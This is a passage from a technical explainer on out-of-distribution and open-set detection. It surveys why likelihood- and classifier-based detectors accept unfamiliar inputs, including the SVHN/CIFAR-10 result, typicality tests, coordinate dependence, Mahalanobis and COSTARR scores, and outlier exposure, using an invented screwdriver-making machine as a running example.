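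The researchers ruled out several simple explanations. PixelCNN and a third kind of model, the variational autoencoder, gave the same result, and so did Glow models trained on faces or on ImageNet. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. Stopping training early would not have helped, since SVHN scored higher throughout. SVHN also scored higher in a version of Glow where the stretching term is the same for every image, so that term does not explain the result, although it had looked responsible at first. The failure occurred in only one direction, as a model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 higher scores.

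Their own explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Its pixels have about the same average values but vary less, with a variance 11% to 21% lower depending on the colour channel. For outsiders q and insiders p* with the same mean, they approximate the gap in average log-likelihood as

½ tr[H (Σ<sub>q</sub> − Σ<sub>p*</sub>)]

where H is the curvature of the model's log density, the Σ terms are the covariances of the two data sets, and tr adds up the diagonal of the matrix. If the log density curves downward, less varied outsiders score higher. Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude, and they worked out its sign only for the Glow with a constant stretching term. But a direct test agreed with it. Moving the pixel values of an image toward mid-grey raised its likelihood, and images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

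### A Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions

The same thing can happen when the model is exactly right. Suppose each accepted example is a list of 1,000 independent numbers drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density of a point at distance r from the centre is a constant minus r²/2, so the centre has the highest density.

In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost no samples land near it. A sample's squared distance from the centre, r², is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1, so r is close to √1000, or about 31.6, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The log density at that distance is about 500 nats lower than at the centre, where one nat is a factor of e, or about 2.7. Yet the chance that a sample lands within a distance of 20 from the centre is less than 1 in 10<sup>68</sup>. Density is probability per unit of volume,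 and the region near the centre has so little volume that it contains almost no probability despite its high density. Nearly all the samples land in a thin shell at a radius of around 31.6, which is called the typical set of the distribution.

Now suppose the outsiders have the same centre but half the variance. Their r² is about 500, so their log density averages about 250 nats higher than the insiders'. The formula above gives the same figure, since the curvature is −1 and the variance differs by −½ in each of 1,000 directions. The standard deviation of the log density is only about 22 nats among insiders and 11 among outsiders, so practically every outsider scores as more familiar than practically every insider, and the AUROC is close to 0. A threshold that keeps 95% of the insiders accepts every point within about 32.8 of the centre, which includes practically all the outsiders.

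Items that are closer to the average than real examples can still be a problem for a conservative concept. In the image experiments, these items were house numbers and blank squares. An optimizer that searched for high density would choose the blank squares.

Distances between samples have a similar problem. The difference between two independent samples has variance 2 in each coordinate, so they are about √2000, or 44.7, apart, with a spread of about 1. Among 10,000 accepted examples, the nearest to a new sample is typically about 41 away and the farthest about 48, so being the nearest neighbour means little. The centre is closer to every sample than the samples are to one another. With a Gaussian kernel of width 44.7, a sample's similarity is about 0.61 to another sample, 0.69 to a half-variance outsider and 0.78 to the centre. A one-class SVM with this kernel would therefore make the same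 mistake as the density model.

The effect grows with the number of dimensions. With three measurements per item, the log density at the centre is only 1.5 nats above the average for samples. The screwdriver machine measures only a few dimensions of each item, so it largely avoids this failure. Features in a real data set are also correlated, which usually makes distances bunch less than in the example.

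### Corrections to the likelihood

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat each input as a background plus a meaningful part. Most of an MNIST picture is black, and black pixels are easy to predict. An image's share of black pixels correlated with its likelihood at 0.85. To cancel the background, they train a second model, p<sub>0</sub>, on copies of the accepted examples in which each position is changed at random with a probability of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. This corruption destroys the objects but keeps the overall statistics, so p<sub>0</sub> learns mainly the background. An item looks familiar if log p(x) − log p<sub>0</sub>(x) is high, where p is the original model.

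This ratio raised the AUROC for MNIST digits against FashionMNIST from 0.089 to 0.994, and for SVHN against CIFAR-10 from 0.095 to 0.930. Ren and colleagues also built a more realistic test from DNA. The insiders were 250-letter fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the outsiders came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. On this test the ratio raised the AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.755, and it did worse on outsiders that were genetically closer to the known bacteria.

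The method also needs a corruption rate. Ren and colleagues chose theirs using other out-of-distribution examples, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, although they say that simulated examples can work. The ratio may also cancel differences that matter. If a machine made an ordinary-looking screwdriver entirely out of an unfamiliar alloy, the change might register mostly as background, and the ratio would discount it.

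Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, put the blame on complexity instead. They took images of random noise and averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks. The likelihood rose at each step, although nothing had changed except how simple the images were. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its compressed file size was stronger than −0.9, so file size alone would detect outsiders about as well, or as badly, as the model. Their corrected score is

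S(x) = −log<sub>2</sub> p(x) − L(x)

with both terms in bits per dimension, where L(x) is the size of the image after lossless compression. This is again a likelihood ratio, with the compressor in the role of a background model for images in general. These are some of the AUROC figures for models trained on CIFAR-10:

| Outsiders | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
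|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction works very well when the out-of-distribution images are much simpler than the in-distribution ones. But the corrected PixelCNN++ is barely better than chance on CIFAR-100, which consists of similar photographs in other categories. On TinyImageNet, the correction makes that model worse.

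Glow's 0.736 on CIFAR-100 is also less impressive than it looks, because the score partly detects whether an image is new to the model, whatever its category. Serrà and colleagues used the model's own training images as the in-distribution set. In the last row, the images treated as out-of-distribution are new photographs from CIFAR-10 itself, which should score 0.5 but score 0.618.

Newer architectures still have the underlying bias. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms it in rectified flows, a recent type of generative model, and cites earlier work that found it in diffusion models.

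The Gaussian example suggests a third correction, which is to reject items whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, test whether inputs lie in the typical set. For a batch of N inputs, the test accepts if

|(1/N) Σ log p(x<sub>n</sub>) + H| ≤ ε

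where H is the entropy of the distribution, so that −H is the average log density of a sample. In the Gaussian example, the centre misses this average by 500 nats and the half-variance outsiders miss it by about 250, so the test easily catches both. On real images, the researchers report success in several of the hard cases from 2018.

As Serrà and colleagues point out, the test was designed for batches of inputs of the same type. Averaging over a batch reduces the noise in the individual likelihoods, but a machine that proposes one screwdriver at a time has no batch to offer. The test also looks at a single number. In the Gaussian example, a point with one coordinate at 31.6 and the other 999 at zero has exactly the typical log density, although that one coordinate is more than 31 standard deviations out. And where outsiders have nearly the same likelihoods as insiders, as CIFAR-100 has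 under PixelCNN++, a test built on the likelihood has little to work with. (A later section describes typicality tests on requests to language models.)

### The same items in different coordinates

All of these corrections assume that the density says something about the item. Le Lan and Dinh argue that it says as much about how someone chose to describe the item, so a better model would not help. If an invertible function f re-expresses a measurement x, the density of the new measurement is

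p(x) / |f′(x)|

It rises where f pushes items together and falls where f pulls them apart.

In an invented case, x is the diameter of a screwdriver's shaft as a share of the largest diameter allowed. Its density is exactly 2x, so thick shafts are more common, and the builder knows this density perfectly. The builder could instead record the cross-sectional area, which goes as x², or the resistance to bending, which goes as x⁴. Each of the three numbers determines the other two, so they carry the same information. Their densities are:

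| Relative diameter | Density, by diameter | Density, by area | Density, by stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

If the builder records diameters, a density threshold that keeps 95% of the screwdrivers rejects every shaft thinner than 0.22. If the builder records stiffness, such a threshold rejects every shaft thicker than about 0.97 and accepts the thinnest. If the builder records area, every shaft has the same density, so the method cannot rank them.

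Le Lan and Dinh prove that for almost any ranking of points, a continuous, invertible change of coordinates can make the density follow that ranking, and the change needs to alter only one coordinate. Typicality tests are also unreliable, because every point passes in coordinates that make the distribution uniform, like the areas above. With two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of one insider and one outsider while leaving the distribution as a whole unchanged. A network that converts its data into a Gaussian therefore doesn't guarantee that either density or typicality will separate insiders from outsiders.

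These transformations are contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh grant that people rarely distort features to fool a detector. But cameras, image processing and downsampling also transform the data, in ways that nobody chose with anomaly detection in mind. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) makes the same point with two overlapping Gaussians, one for background events and one for the signal. A change of variables can place the signal where the background density is highest.

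A more serious objection is that house numbers and photographs of animals may not overlap. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would then give SVHN a density of zero in any coordinates, and the failures would come from poor estimates. Le Lan and Dinh mention a concurrent paper that takes this view. They answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the data makes both densities positive everywhere. Practical models also spread some probability over all possible images, so they will not produce the zeros that the objection relies on.

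The choice of coordinates for a conservative concept sets the unit of volume on which "size" depends. A builder who records stiffness rather than thickness makes a millimetre of difference between thick shafts count for more than a millimetre between thin ones. Choosing the representation is therefore part of choosing the concept, and the specification should state the choice and the reason for it. A simple check is to refit the density after re-expressing a few measurements, for example as logarithms, and see which items cross the concept's boundary. If any of those items matter, a person has to decide where they belong, because the data alone do not determine the boundary there.

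### What a detector needs besides p(x)

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the whole plan on the ground that it leaves out half of the comparison. By Bayes' rule, whether x is an outsider depends on the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x)

and knowing the denominator alone tells one nothing about the ratio in general. The ratio is also the same in any coordinates, since a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. (The paper also criticizes detectors built on classifiers, which the next section covers.)

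In their example, insiders come from N(0,1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and outsiders come from N(2,1). The logarithm of the ratio of outsider to insider density is 2x − 2, so the best possible score is x. The true density of the insiders instead ranks items by their distance from 0, which gives −2 and 2 the same rank. Its AUROC is about 0.86, against 0.92 for the ratio. With thresholds that accept 95% of insiders, the density accepts about 48% of outsiders and the ratio about 36%. A model that wrongly puts the insiders' mean far to the left would rank items by x and do as well as the ratio, despite describing the insiders very badly.

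Li and colleagues find the same conflict in trained models. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to a network's features for ImageNet photographs, then steadily worsened the fit by gradually replacing the measured covariance with a plain one. Detection of ImageNet-OOD, a near-outsider set, improved at every step. Among normalizing flows of different sizes trained on photographs of faces, those with the worst likelihoods detected CIFAR-10 images poorly, but past a certain point better likelihoods went with lower AUROC.

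They also tested the Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator trained on ImageNet. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and its error gives an approximate bound on the likelihood. As an unfamiliarity score, this error worked reasonably well on iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and animals, but failed badly on close-up photographs of textures. The model often restored noisy textures accurately even though it had never trained on them, so a low error did not mean that an image was familiar.

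A density model can also accurately capture differences that don't help detect outsiders. In another of their examples, the accepted images cover 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If the model captures the frequency of each breed, it may assign any dog about a hundredth of the density it assigns any cat, because each dog breed is rarer. This difference is useless for detecting animals that are neither. Li and colleagues recommend modelling only a coarse description of each item, with the attributes that separate insiders from outsiders and ideally nothing more, though they admit that such a description is hard to specify.

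Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, detect out-of-distribution images without a density model. They measure how much a new image would increase the diversity of the accepted ones, and they report state-of-the-art results on image benchmarks even with only 1% of the training data. They still have to choose a representation, because they measure diversity by the angles between features taken from a trained classifier.

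The ratio can accept values unlike any insider, which is a problem for a conservative concept. In the example with two Gaussians, it accepts everything below about 1.65, including −100, which is far from both insiders and outsiders. Like the "all odd numbers" rule, it excludes one known kind of outsider and accepts everything else. Le Lan and Dinh note that Bishop's density threshold is also a ratio, with outsiders assumed to be spread evenly over the space. This at least keeps the acceptance region bounded.

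A builder can accept only items that pass both tests. If the density test rejects anything more than 3 from the centre and the ratio test rejects anything above 1.65, the accepted region runs from −3 to 1.65. The combined test still accepts about 95% of insiders and 36% of these outsiders, but it no longer accepts −100.

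## Rejecting the unknown with a classifier of known categories

A builder who can't describe the unknown inputs may still have labelled examples of several known categories. The screwdriver machine, for instance, might come with a classifier that tells screwdrivers from chisels and awls. To do this, a network has to learn features of the objects themselves, whereas the background accounts for much of the density a model assigns to an image's pixels. Many methods for open-set recognition and OOD detection therefore use a trained classifier's outputs or features to judge whether an input belongs to any known category.

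### Territory without limits

An ordinary classifier computes a number for each of its K categories, the logit f<sub>k</sub>(x), and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

p<sub>k</sub>(x) = exp f<sub>k</sub>(x) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp f<sub>j</sub>(x)

The classifier's probabilities for the known categories add up to 1, which leaves nothing for "none of these". Training moves the boundaries between categories until they separate the labelled examples, but it doesn't require the boundaries to enclose any one category. Each category therefore usually includes all the space on its side of the boundaries, however far that space is from the examples.

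Scheirer and colleagues defined a measure of this problem in 2013. They call the space far from all the training examples open space. Let S be a large ball that contains the examples, O the open space inside it, and f(x) a rule that equals 1 where it accepts and 0 where it rejects. The open space risk is

R<sub>O</sub>(f) = ∫<sub>O</sub> f(x) dx / ∫<sub>S</sub> f(x) dx

or the share of the accepted territory that is open space. They propose choosing the rule that minimizes a weighted sum of this risk and the error on the training data. The idea is close to a conservative concept, with open space risk taking the place of size.

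Suppose the training screwdrivers have shafts of every length from 60 to 200 mm, the awls range from 20 to 50 mm, and "far" means more than 5 mm from any example. A classifier that uses only length might put its boundary at 55 mm and label everything longer a screwdriver. If S ends at one metre, the classifier accepts a 945 mm range as screwdrivers, of which 795 mm is open space, so the risk is 0.84. If S ends at ten metres, the risk is 0.98. An upper limit at 205 mm would reduce the risk to zero in both cases. The risk also depends on the coordinates, as any measure of volume does.

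The obvious fix is to reject inputs whose highest class probability is low. Bendale and Boult tried this in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) and found that it helps somewhat, but it doesn't satisfy the formal definition of open-set recognition.

### Why confidence grows with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such a threshold cannot close the boundary for a very common type of network. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network only multiplies by constants and adds constants, so every logit has the form

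f<sub>k</sub>(x) = v<sub>k</sub> · x + a<sub>k</sub>

The switches divide the input space into a finite number of convex regions, each with its own v<sub>k</sub> and a<sub>k</sub>. Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, which moves it away from the origin along a straight line. The line cannot leave a convex region and come back to it, and there are only finitely many regions, so from some point on it stays in one. In that last region, the category k with the largest v<sub>k</sub> · x leads each rival j by

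α (v<sub>k</sub> − v<sub>j</sub>) · x + a<sub>k</sub> − a<sub>j</sub>

The lead grows in proportion to α. Since p<sub>k</sub> = 1 / (1 + Σ<sub>j≠k</sub> exp(−lead over j)), the confidence tends to 1. With two categories and equal constants, a lead of 1 gives a confidence of 73%, and ten times the distance gives 99.995%. The proof requires the v<sub>k</sub> in the last region to differ from one another, which they almost always do in a trained network. If all the logits are divided by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, the confidence still tends to 1, but at a greater distance.

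Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images. Hein and colleagues tested images by scaling up random noise until the network classified it with 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they forced the scaled noise back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still received a confidence above 95%. A tool's dimensions have no fixed upper limit, so the screwdriver machine is more exposed to the problem than a camera is.

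A classifier avoids this defect if each logit is a weighted sum of Gaussian kernels centred on the training examples. Far from the data, all the kernels approach zero, so each of the K categories gets a probability of about 1/K. A one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel accepts only a bounded region for the same reason.

### Scores from logits and from features

The last layer of a typical classifier takes a list of features z and computes the logits as f<sub>k</sub> = w<sub>k</sub> · z + b<sub>k</sub>. Detectors can use the logits, the features or both. The most common scores, written so that a high value means unfamiliar, are:

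| Score | Formula for u(x) |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | 1 − max<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub> |
| Maximum logit | −max<sub>k</sub> f<sub>k</sub> |
| Energy | −log Σ<sub>k</sub> exp f<sub>k</sub> |
| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | min<sub>k</sub> (z − μ<sub>k</sub>)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (z − μ<sub>k</sub>) |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance from z to the m-th nearest training example's features |

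MSP depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all of them doesn't change it. Energy is roughly the negative of the largest logit, so it also depends on the logits' overall level. In the Mahalanobis formula, μ<sub>k</sub> is the mean of the features in category k and Σ is the covariance within categories. The score measures distance relative to the usual spread, and amounts to a Gaussian density model fitted to features rather than pixels. The nearest-neighbour score doesn't assume the features follow a distribution of any particular shape, but computing it requires searching the stored training features for every new input.

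An invented classifier with two features shows how these scores can disagree. It sorts tools into screwdrivers and chisels, using the first feature as the screwdriver logit and the second as the chisel logit. The features average (6, 1) for screwdrivers and (1, 6) for chisels, and each varies independently with a variance of 1. Someone then submits a plain steel rod with features (3.5, 0).

- Its softmax probability for "screwdriver" is exp 3.5 / (exp 3.5 + exp 0) = 0.97, so its MSP score is 0.03.
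- Its energy is −log(exp 3.5 + exp 0) = −3.5.
- Its squared Mahalanobis distance to the screwdrivers is (3.5 − 6)² + (0 − 1)² = 7.25.

The table compares these values with thresholds that accept 95% of the known tools. It also includes a second object, a bundle of welded screwdriver shafts, with features (12, 4).

| Score | Threshold | Steel rod | Welded bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.065 | 0.03, accepted | 0.0003, accepted |
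| Energy | −4.4 | −3.5, rejected | −12, accepted |
| Mahalanobis | 6.0 | 7.25, rejected | 45, rejected |

The rod looks slightly like a screwdriver and even less like a chisel. MSP depends only on the difference between the two logits, so it doesn't reflect that both are low. The energy score does, so it catches the rod. The bundle has too much of a familiar feature, so on both scores it appears more familiar than an average screwdriver.

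OpenMax, Bendale and Boult's own method, adds a probability for "unknown". As Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, describe it, the method computes the mean features of each category and fits a Weibull distribution to distances from that mean. The fit uses only the largest distances among the correctly classified training examples. It relies on extreme-value theory, which shows that the extremes of large samples tend to follow one of a few curves, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. For a distance d above a starting point τ, the fitted curve is

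F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/s)<sup>κ</sup>)

where s and κ set its scale and shape. In a simplified version that revises only the top category, OpenMax moves a share F(d) of that category's logit to "unknown" and then applies softmax again. The full method revises several top categories, the lower-ranked ones by less.

The steel rod is √7.25 ≈ 2.69 from the screwdriver mean. If the fit gives τ = 2, s = 0.5 and κ = 1, then F is 0.75. The screwdriver's logit falls from 3.5 to about 0.87, "unknown" gets the other 2.63, and the chisel's logit stays at 0. Softmax then gives "unknown" a probability of 80%.

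Rabinowitz and colleagues judge that OpenMax and a later method based on similar fits did little better in experiments than a good ordinary classifier. Like the Mahalanobis score, OpenMax limits how far an accepted input can be from the examples, but only in feature space, a weakness it shares with Deep SVDD.

### Outlier exposure and the "other" category

Outlier exposure changes the classifier itself. The builder collects a set of unrelated outsiders, D<sub>out</sub>, and trains the network to be maximally unsure about them:

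minimize E<sub>in</sub>[CE(f(x), y)] + α E<sub>out</sub>[CE(f(x′), uniform)]

CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, and "uniform" is a target of 1/K for every category. The alternative is to give the outside examples their own label, "other", so that the network has K + 1 categories.

The choice of outsiders matters a great deal. Hein and colleagues used random noise, which raised the AUROC of the confidence score against house numbers from 0.850 to 0.978 for a network trained on CIFAR-10. Against CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar to CIFAR-10's, the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.856 to 0.850. This is to be expected, because noise contains no information about outsiders that resemble the training set.

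Real photographs are more informative outsiders, but training on them can reduce accuracy on the known categories. When Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with outsiders from TinyImageNet, detection improved on most of their tests for new categories, though not on handwritten digits. But the network became less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy on altered or differently sourced images of the same categories fell by more than 10%. A conservative concept could tolerate part of this loss, since a network that is unsure about a blurred screwdriver will probably reject it. The loss would matter more to a builder who needs the concept to work with a new camera.

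van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, found a worse problem at larger scale. On small CIFAR benchmarks, training with outsiders improved open-set performance by up to 5.9 percentage points. On their hardest ImageNet test, outlier exposure did worse than ordinary training with most of the scores they tried.

They trace the failure to the size of the features. An easy way to make a network unsure is to shrink its features toward zero, which makes the logits nearly equal. If the training outsiders resemble a known category, that category's features shrink too. Its members then become hard to tell from outsiders or from one another, and no score computed afterwards can restore the lost information. They reproduced this with handwritten digits, using training outsiders that looked like a 1 or a 9. The system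 accepted and correctly identified only 58.1% to 88.7% of the 1s, depending on the method, against more than 96.7% for digits without lookalikes.

The "other" category avoided this collapse. The network needs large features for an outsider to label it "other" with near certainty, so training doesn't push them to shrink. Van den Bergh and colleagues report that this simple method consistently beat the alternatives at every scale, and they recommend it when the outsiders used in training resemble the known categories.

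Li and colleagues are less optimistic about this approach. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in "other", but it often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known categories. The two results are compatible if the benefit depends on how closely the training outsiders resemble the later ones. In the ImageNet tests, both groups of outsiders came from the same collection. An optimizer's designs need not resemble anything in the builder's collection, so a classifier may fail to reject them, as Li's network often did with hamsters.

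### The case for a better classifier

Building a more accurate classifier may be an alternative to changing the training objective. In 2022, Vaze and colleagues argued that classifiers that are better at telling known categories apart also tend to be better at rejecting unknown ones. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) say in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that this matches their experience. They also report, from Vaze and colleagues' work, that the maximum logit of a well-trained classifier can perform as well as methods designed for open-set recognition.

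Later evidence partly supports the claim. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks of nine architectures, using MSP to detect unfamiliar photographs. Among networks with low to medium ImageNet accuracy, AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, results varied much more on ImageNet-OOD, whose unknown categories are close to the known ones, and the pretraining data mattered more. The networks with the best AUROCs had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn, so some of their success came from having already trained on the "unknown" categories.

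Even accurate classifiers still have difficulty with unknown categories that resemble known ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for networks' tendency to confuse the two with high confidence.

### Missing features rather than new ones

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis offers an explanation for both the successes and the trap. It holds that a classifier's logits flag a new object mainly because familiar features are missing, rather than because novel ones are present. Most features in a network activate when a particular learned pattern is present. A new object contains fewer of the patterns used to recognize the known categories, so fewer features activate and the logits are lower.

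In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 categories, an average picture from those categories activated about 10 features above 1, while one from the other four categories activated only 6. To check that the missing features responded to the objects and not their backgrounds, the researchers trained another network on eight categories, including dogs, boats and trains. They blurred the object in each test picture, left the background sharp, and recorded which features changed. Features that weakened were responding to something in the object, while those that strengthened were responding to the object's absence.

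They used this classification to analyse 857 pictures from seven new categories. In the picture with the lowest maximum logit, weak responses from expected features lowered the logit by 6.23 compared with an average member of the chosen category. Features that respond to something missing lowered it by another 1.11. The other two types, which would register unexpected patterns, together contributed only 0.18. Across all the pictures, the expected features accounted for almost all the variation in the score. These features were even more active in the new objects that looked most familiar than in average members of the known category.

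The detailed measurements cover only one network and the maximum logit, so they don't establish the hypothesis for every detector. But they explain why logit scores can work well on benchmarks and still be unsafe. Most new animals and vehicles lack some feature that the known ones have, but a dangerous version of a known object may have all the usual features.

Suppose a machine makes an ordinary screwdriver and coats the handle with a colourless poison. In the invented classifier above, its features are still (6, 1). The MSP score is 0.007, the energy is −6.0 and the Mahalanobis distance is zero, all well within the thresholds for acceptance. The coating changes neither feature, because it did not help distinguish screwdrivers from chisels.

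The network might also have a third feature that responds to the poison, perhaps because another category in its training set required it. This feature is near zero in ordinary screwdrivers and has a weight of only 0.01 in the screwdriver logit. If the coating raises the feature to 10, the logit changes by 0.1, so the logit scores barely change. But if the feature's usual variance is 1, the Mahalanobis distance rises by 100, so the Mahalanobis detector rejects the screwdriver.

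As with the poisoned burrito, detection can fail because no feature responds to the poison or because the score gives that feature too little weight. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) discusses a related difficulty with small defects on otherwise normal objects, which still contain plenty of familiar features. It proposes adding a separate score for novel features. A scratch at least hides some of the surface beneath it, and so removes some familiar detail. The invisible coating doesn't even do that. (Attacks on familiarity scores, the subject of *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023), come in a later section.)

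### How much the features can reveal

Li and colleagues measured how often each of these two problems occurs. Their central objection is that a classifier's features and logits do not measure whether an input came from another distribution. Distance in feature space shows whether the features are unusual, and the logits show how unsure the network is about which known label to assign.

In a small experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks reached about 95% accuracy. But when the Mahalanobis distance was used to detect dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The network didn't need to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs to separate cats from airplanes and trucks. In a similar test, a network trained on cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks.

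For larger networks, the researchers built what they call an oracle, a linear classifier trained to separate the features of ImageNet photographs from those of outsiders. They then tested it on new examples of both. A real detector can't be trained this way because it doesn't know the outsiders in advance. The researchers treat any remaining error as irreducible, reasoning that if the oracle can't separate the groups, the features don't contain the necessary information. This is slightly too strong, because a curved boundary might separate groups that a flat one can't. But the test is reasonable, and even the oracle made errors on the harder outsiders.

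The gap between the oracle and an actual detector shows how much information the detector fails to use. Much of this gap came from irrelevant features, which add to the distance without helping to separate the groups. When the researchers used their knowledge of the outsiders to keep only the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the choice did not transfer. For one network, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist photographs. A builder can't make this selection in advance without knowing what the outsiders will be.

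The logit scores also performed badly. With ImageNet as the insiders, Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three sets of outsiders. The average FPR95 of MSP was 66.5%, meaning that a threshold accepting 95% of insiders also accepted about two thirds of outsiders. Maximum logit, energy and entropy (another measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread) also averaged over 60%. Results varied widely between networks. With the maximum logit, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, which had a very large pretraining set, accepted 45% of ImageNet-OOD, while the small ResNet-18 accepted 85%. Both figures are thousands of times the limit of 1 in 10,000 in the screwdriver specification.

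Two kinds of photograph caused much of the difficulty. Some in-distribution photographs show several objects, so more than one label fits and the network has low confidence in any one of them. Logit scores then wrongly mark these photographs as unfamiliar, and the AUROC for telling them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. The second kind was pictures of striped textures. The networks were as confident about these as about in-distribution photographs, and detection was close to chance. The problem also occurs with text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from a different collection at the same setting, so its scores were useless for telling the two collections apart.

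Combining logits with features did not reliably help, because the logits are computed from the features and overlap where the features do. Larger networks improved results, but slowly. Even with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the oracle still had more than 5% error on ImageNet-OOD, and the best practical detector did much worse.

The objection is strongest for networks with only a few known categories, like the one that confused dogs with cats. A network that has to separate a thousand categories needs many more features, and broad pretraining adds still more. This weakens the claim that training doesn't push a classifier to learn what distinguishes outsiders. But the extra features don't help with a danger that the network never had to detect to separate those categories, such as the coating on the handle.

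### Methods from 2025 and 2026

The newest open-set methods mostly try to use information that older scores discard. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that small weights in the last layer help the classifier by suppressing features that matter only for other categories, but also hide unexpected activity in those features. In their data, every feature had a large weight for at least one category and very little weight for others. The third feature in the poison example is in the same situation.

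Their method, COSTARR, therefore compares an input with its predicted category both before and after the weights take effect. It joins the features z to the products z ⊙ w<sub>k</sub>, where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. It then measures the cosine of the angle between this long list and the category's average list:

familiarity = (rescaled maximum logit) × ½ (1 + cosine)

For one ImageNet category, the researchers compared 40 members with the 40 outsiders that the network most confidently assigned to it. The average logits were close, at 8.96 for members and 8.14 for outsiders. The average COSTARR scores separated the two groups much more clearly, at 0.647 and 0.369. The researchers also report statistically significant improvements over earlier methods across five network architectures.

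The cosine detects a novel feature only if the feature is strong. In the poison example, a third feature of 10 reduces the cosine between the screwdriver's features and the average from 1 to 0.52. If the coating raises the feature only to 1, the cosine is still 0.99, well within the ordinary variation among screwdrivers. Pasarkar and Dieng's diversity score also uses angles, so it has the same limit. The efficient version keeps only the most important direction for each category.

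Neither method resolves the part of the criticism about missing features. Van den Bergh and colleagues note that if the features of known and unknown objects overlap, no later processing can separate them. Their remedy, the "other" category, can change the features, but it needs suitable training examples from outside the known categories. They also trained every network from scratch so that it could not learn the unknown categories during pretraining. The COSTARR experiments used pretrained networks, which still allows a fair comparison between scores on the same network but may make all of them look better than they would on something truly new.

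Researchers also disagree about whether unknown objects produce longer or shorter feature vectors than known ones, and some scores depend on the answer. PostMax, which *COSTARR* treats as the previous state of the art, divides the maximum logit by the length of the feature vector, on the assumption that unknown objects have longer vectors. Dietterich and Guyer review evidence that unknown objects have shorter ones. Rabinowitz and colleagues find no consistent pattern across networks, and warn that PostMax's division would make detection worse where unknown objects have shorter vectors. A builder should check the vector lengths on the actual network before using a score that depends on them.

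A builder can use the oracle test for the same purpose, by making a few hundred harmless stand-ins for the dangers in the specification, such as screwdrivers with an invisible coating, and training a linear classifier to separate their features from those of accepted examples. If the classifier fails on new stand-ins, the builder probably needs another sensor or a differently trained network. If it succeeds but the chosen score still accepts them, the features contain the necessary information but the score doesn't use it. The builder can then add the stand-ins as an "other" category, or keep the linear classifier as a separate check for that danger.

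## Using disagreement between models as the boundary

A test with harmless stand-ins covers only the dangers that a builder can name. Taylor and colleagues' suggestion of keeping to things that are unambiguously positive might cover some of the others. One way to make the suggestion precise is to collect every hypothesis that fits the labelled examples, a collection called the version space V, and accept an input only if all of them accept it:

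A = {x : h(x) = 1 for every h in V}

A single hypothesis that excludes unfamiliar chemicals would then be enough to keep out a poison that nobody had thought of.

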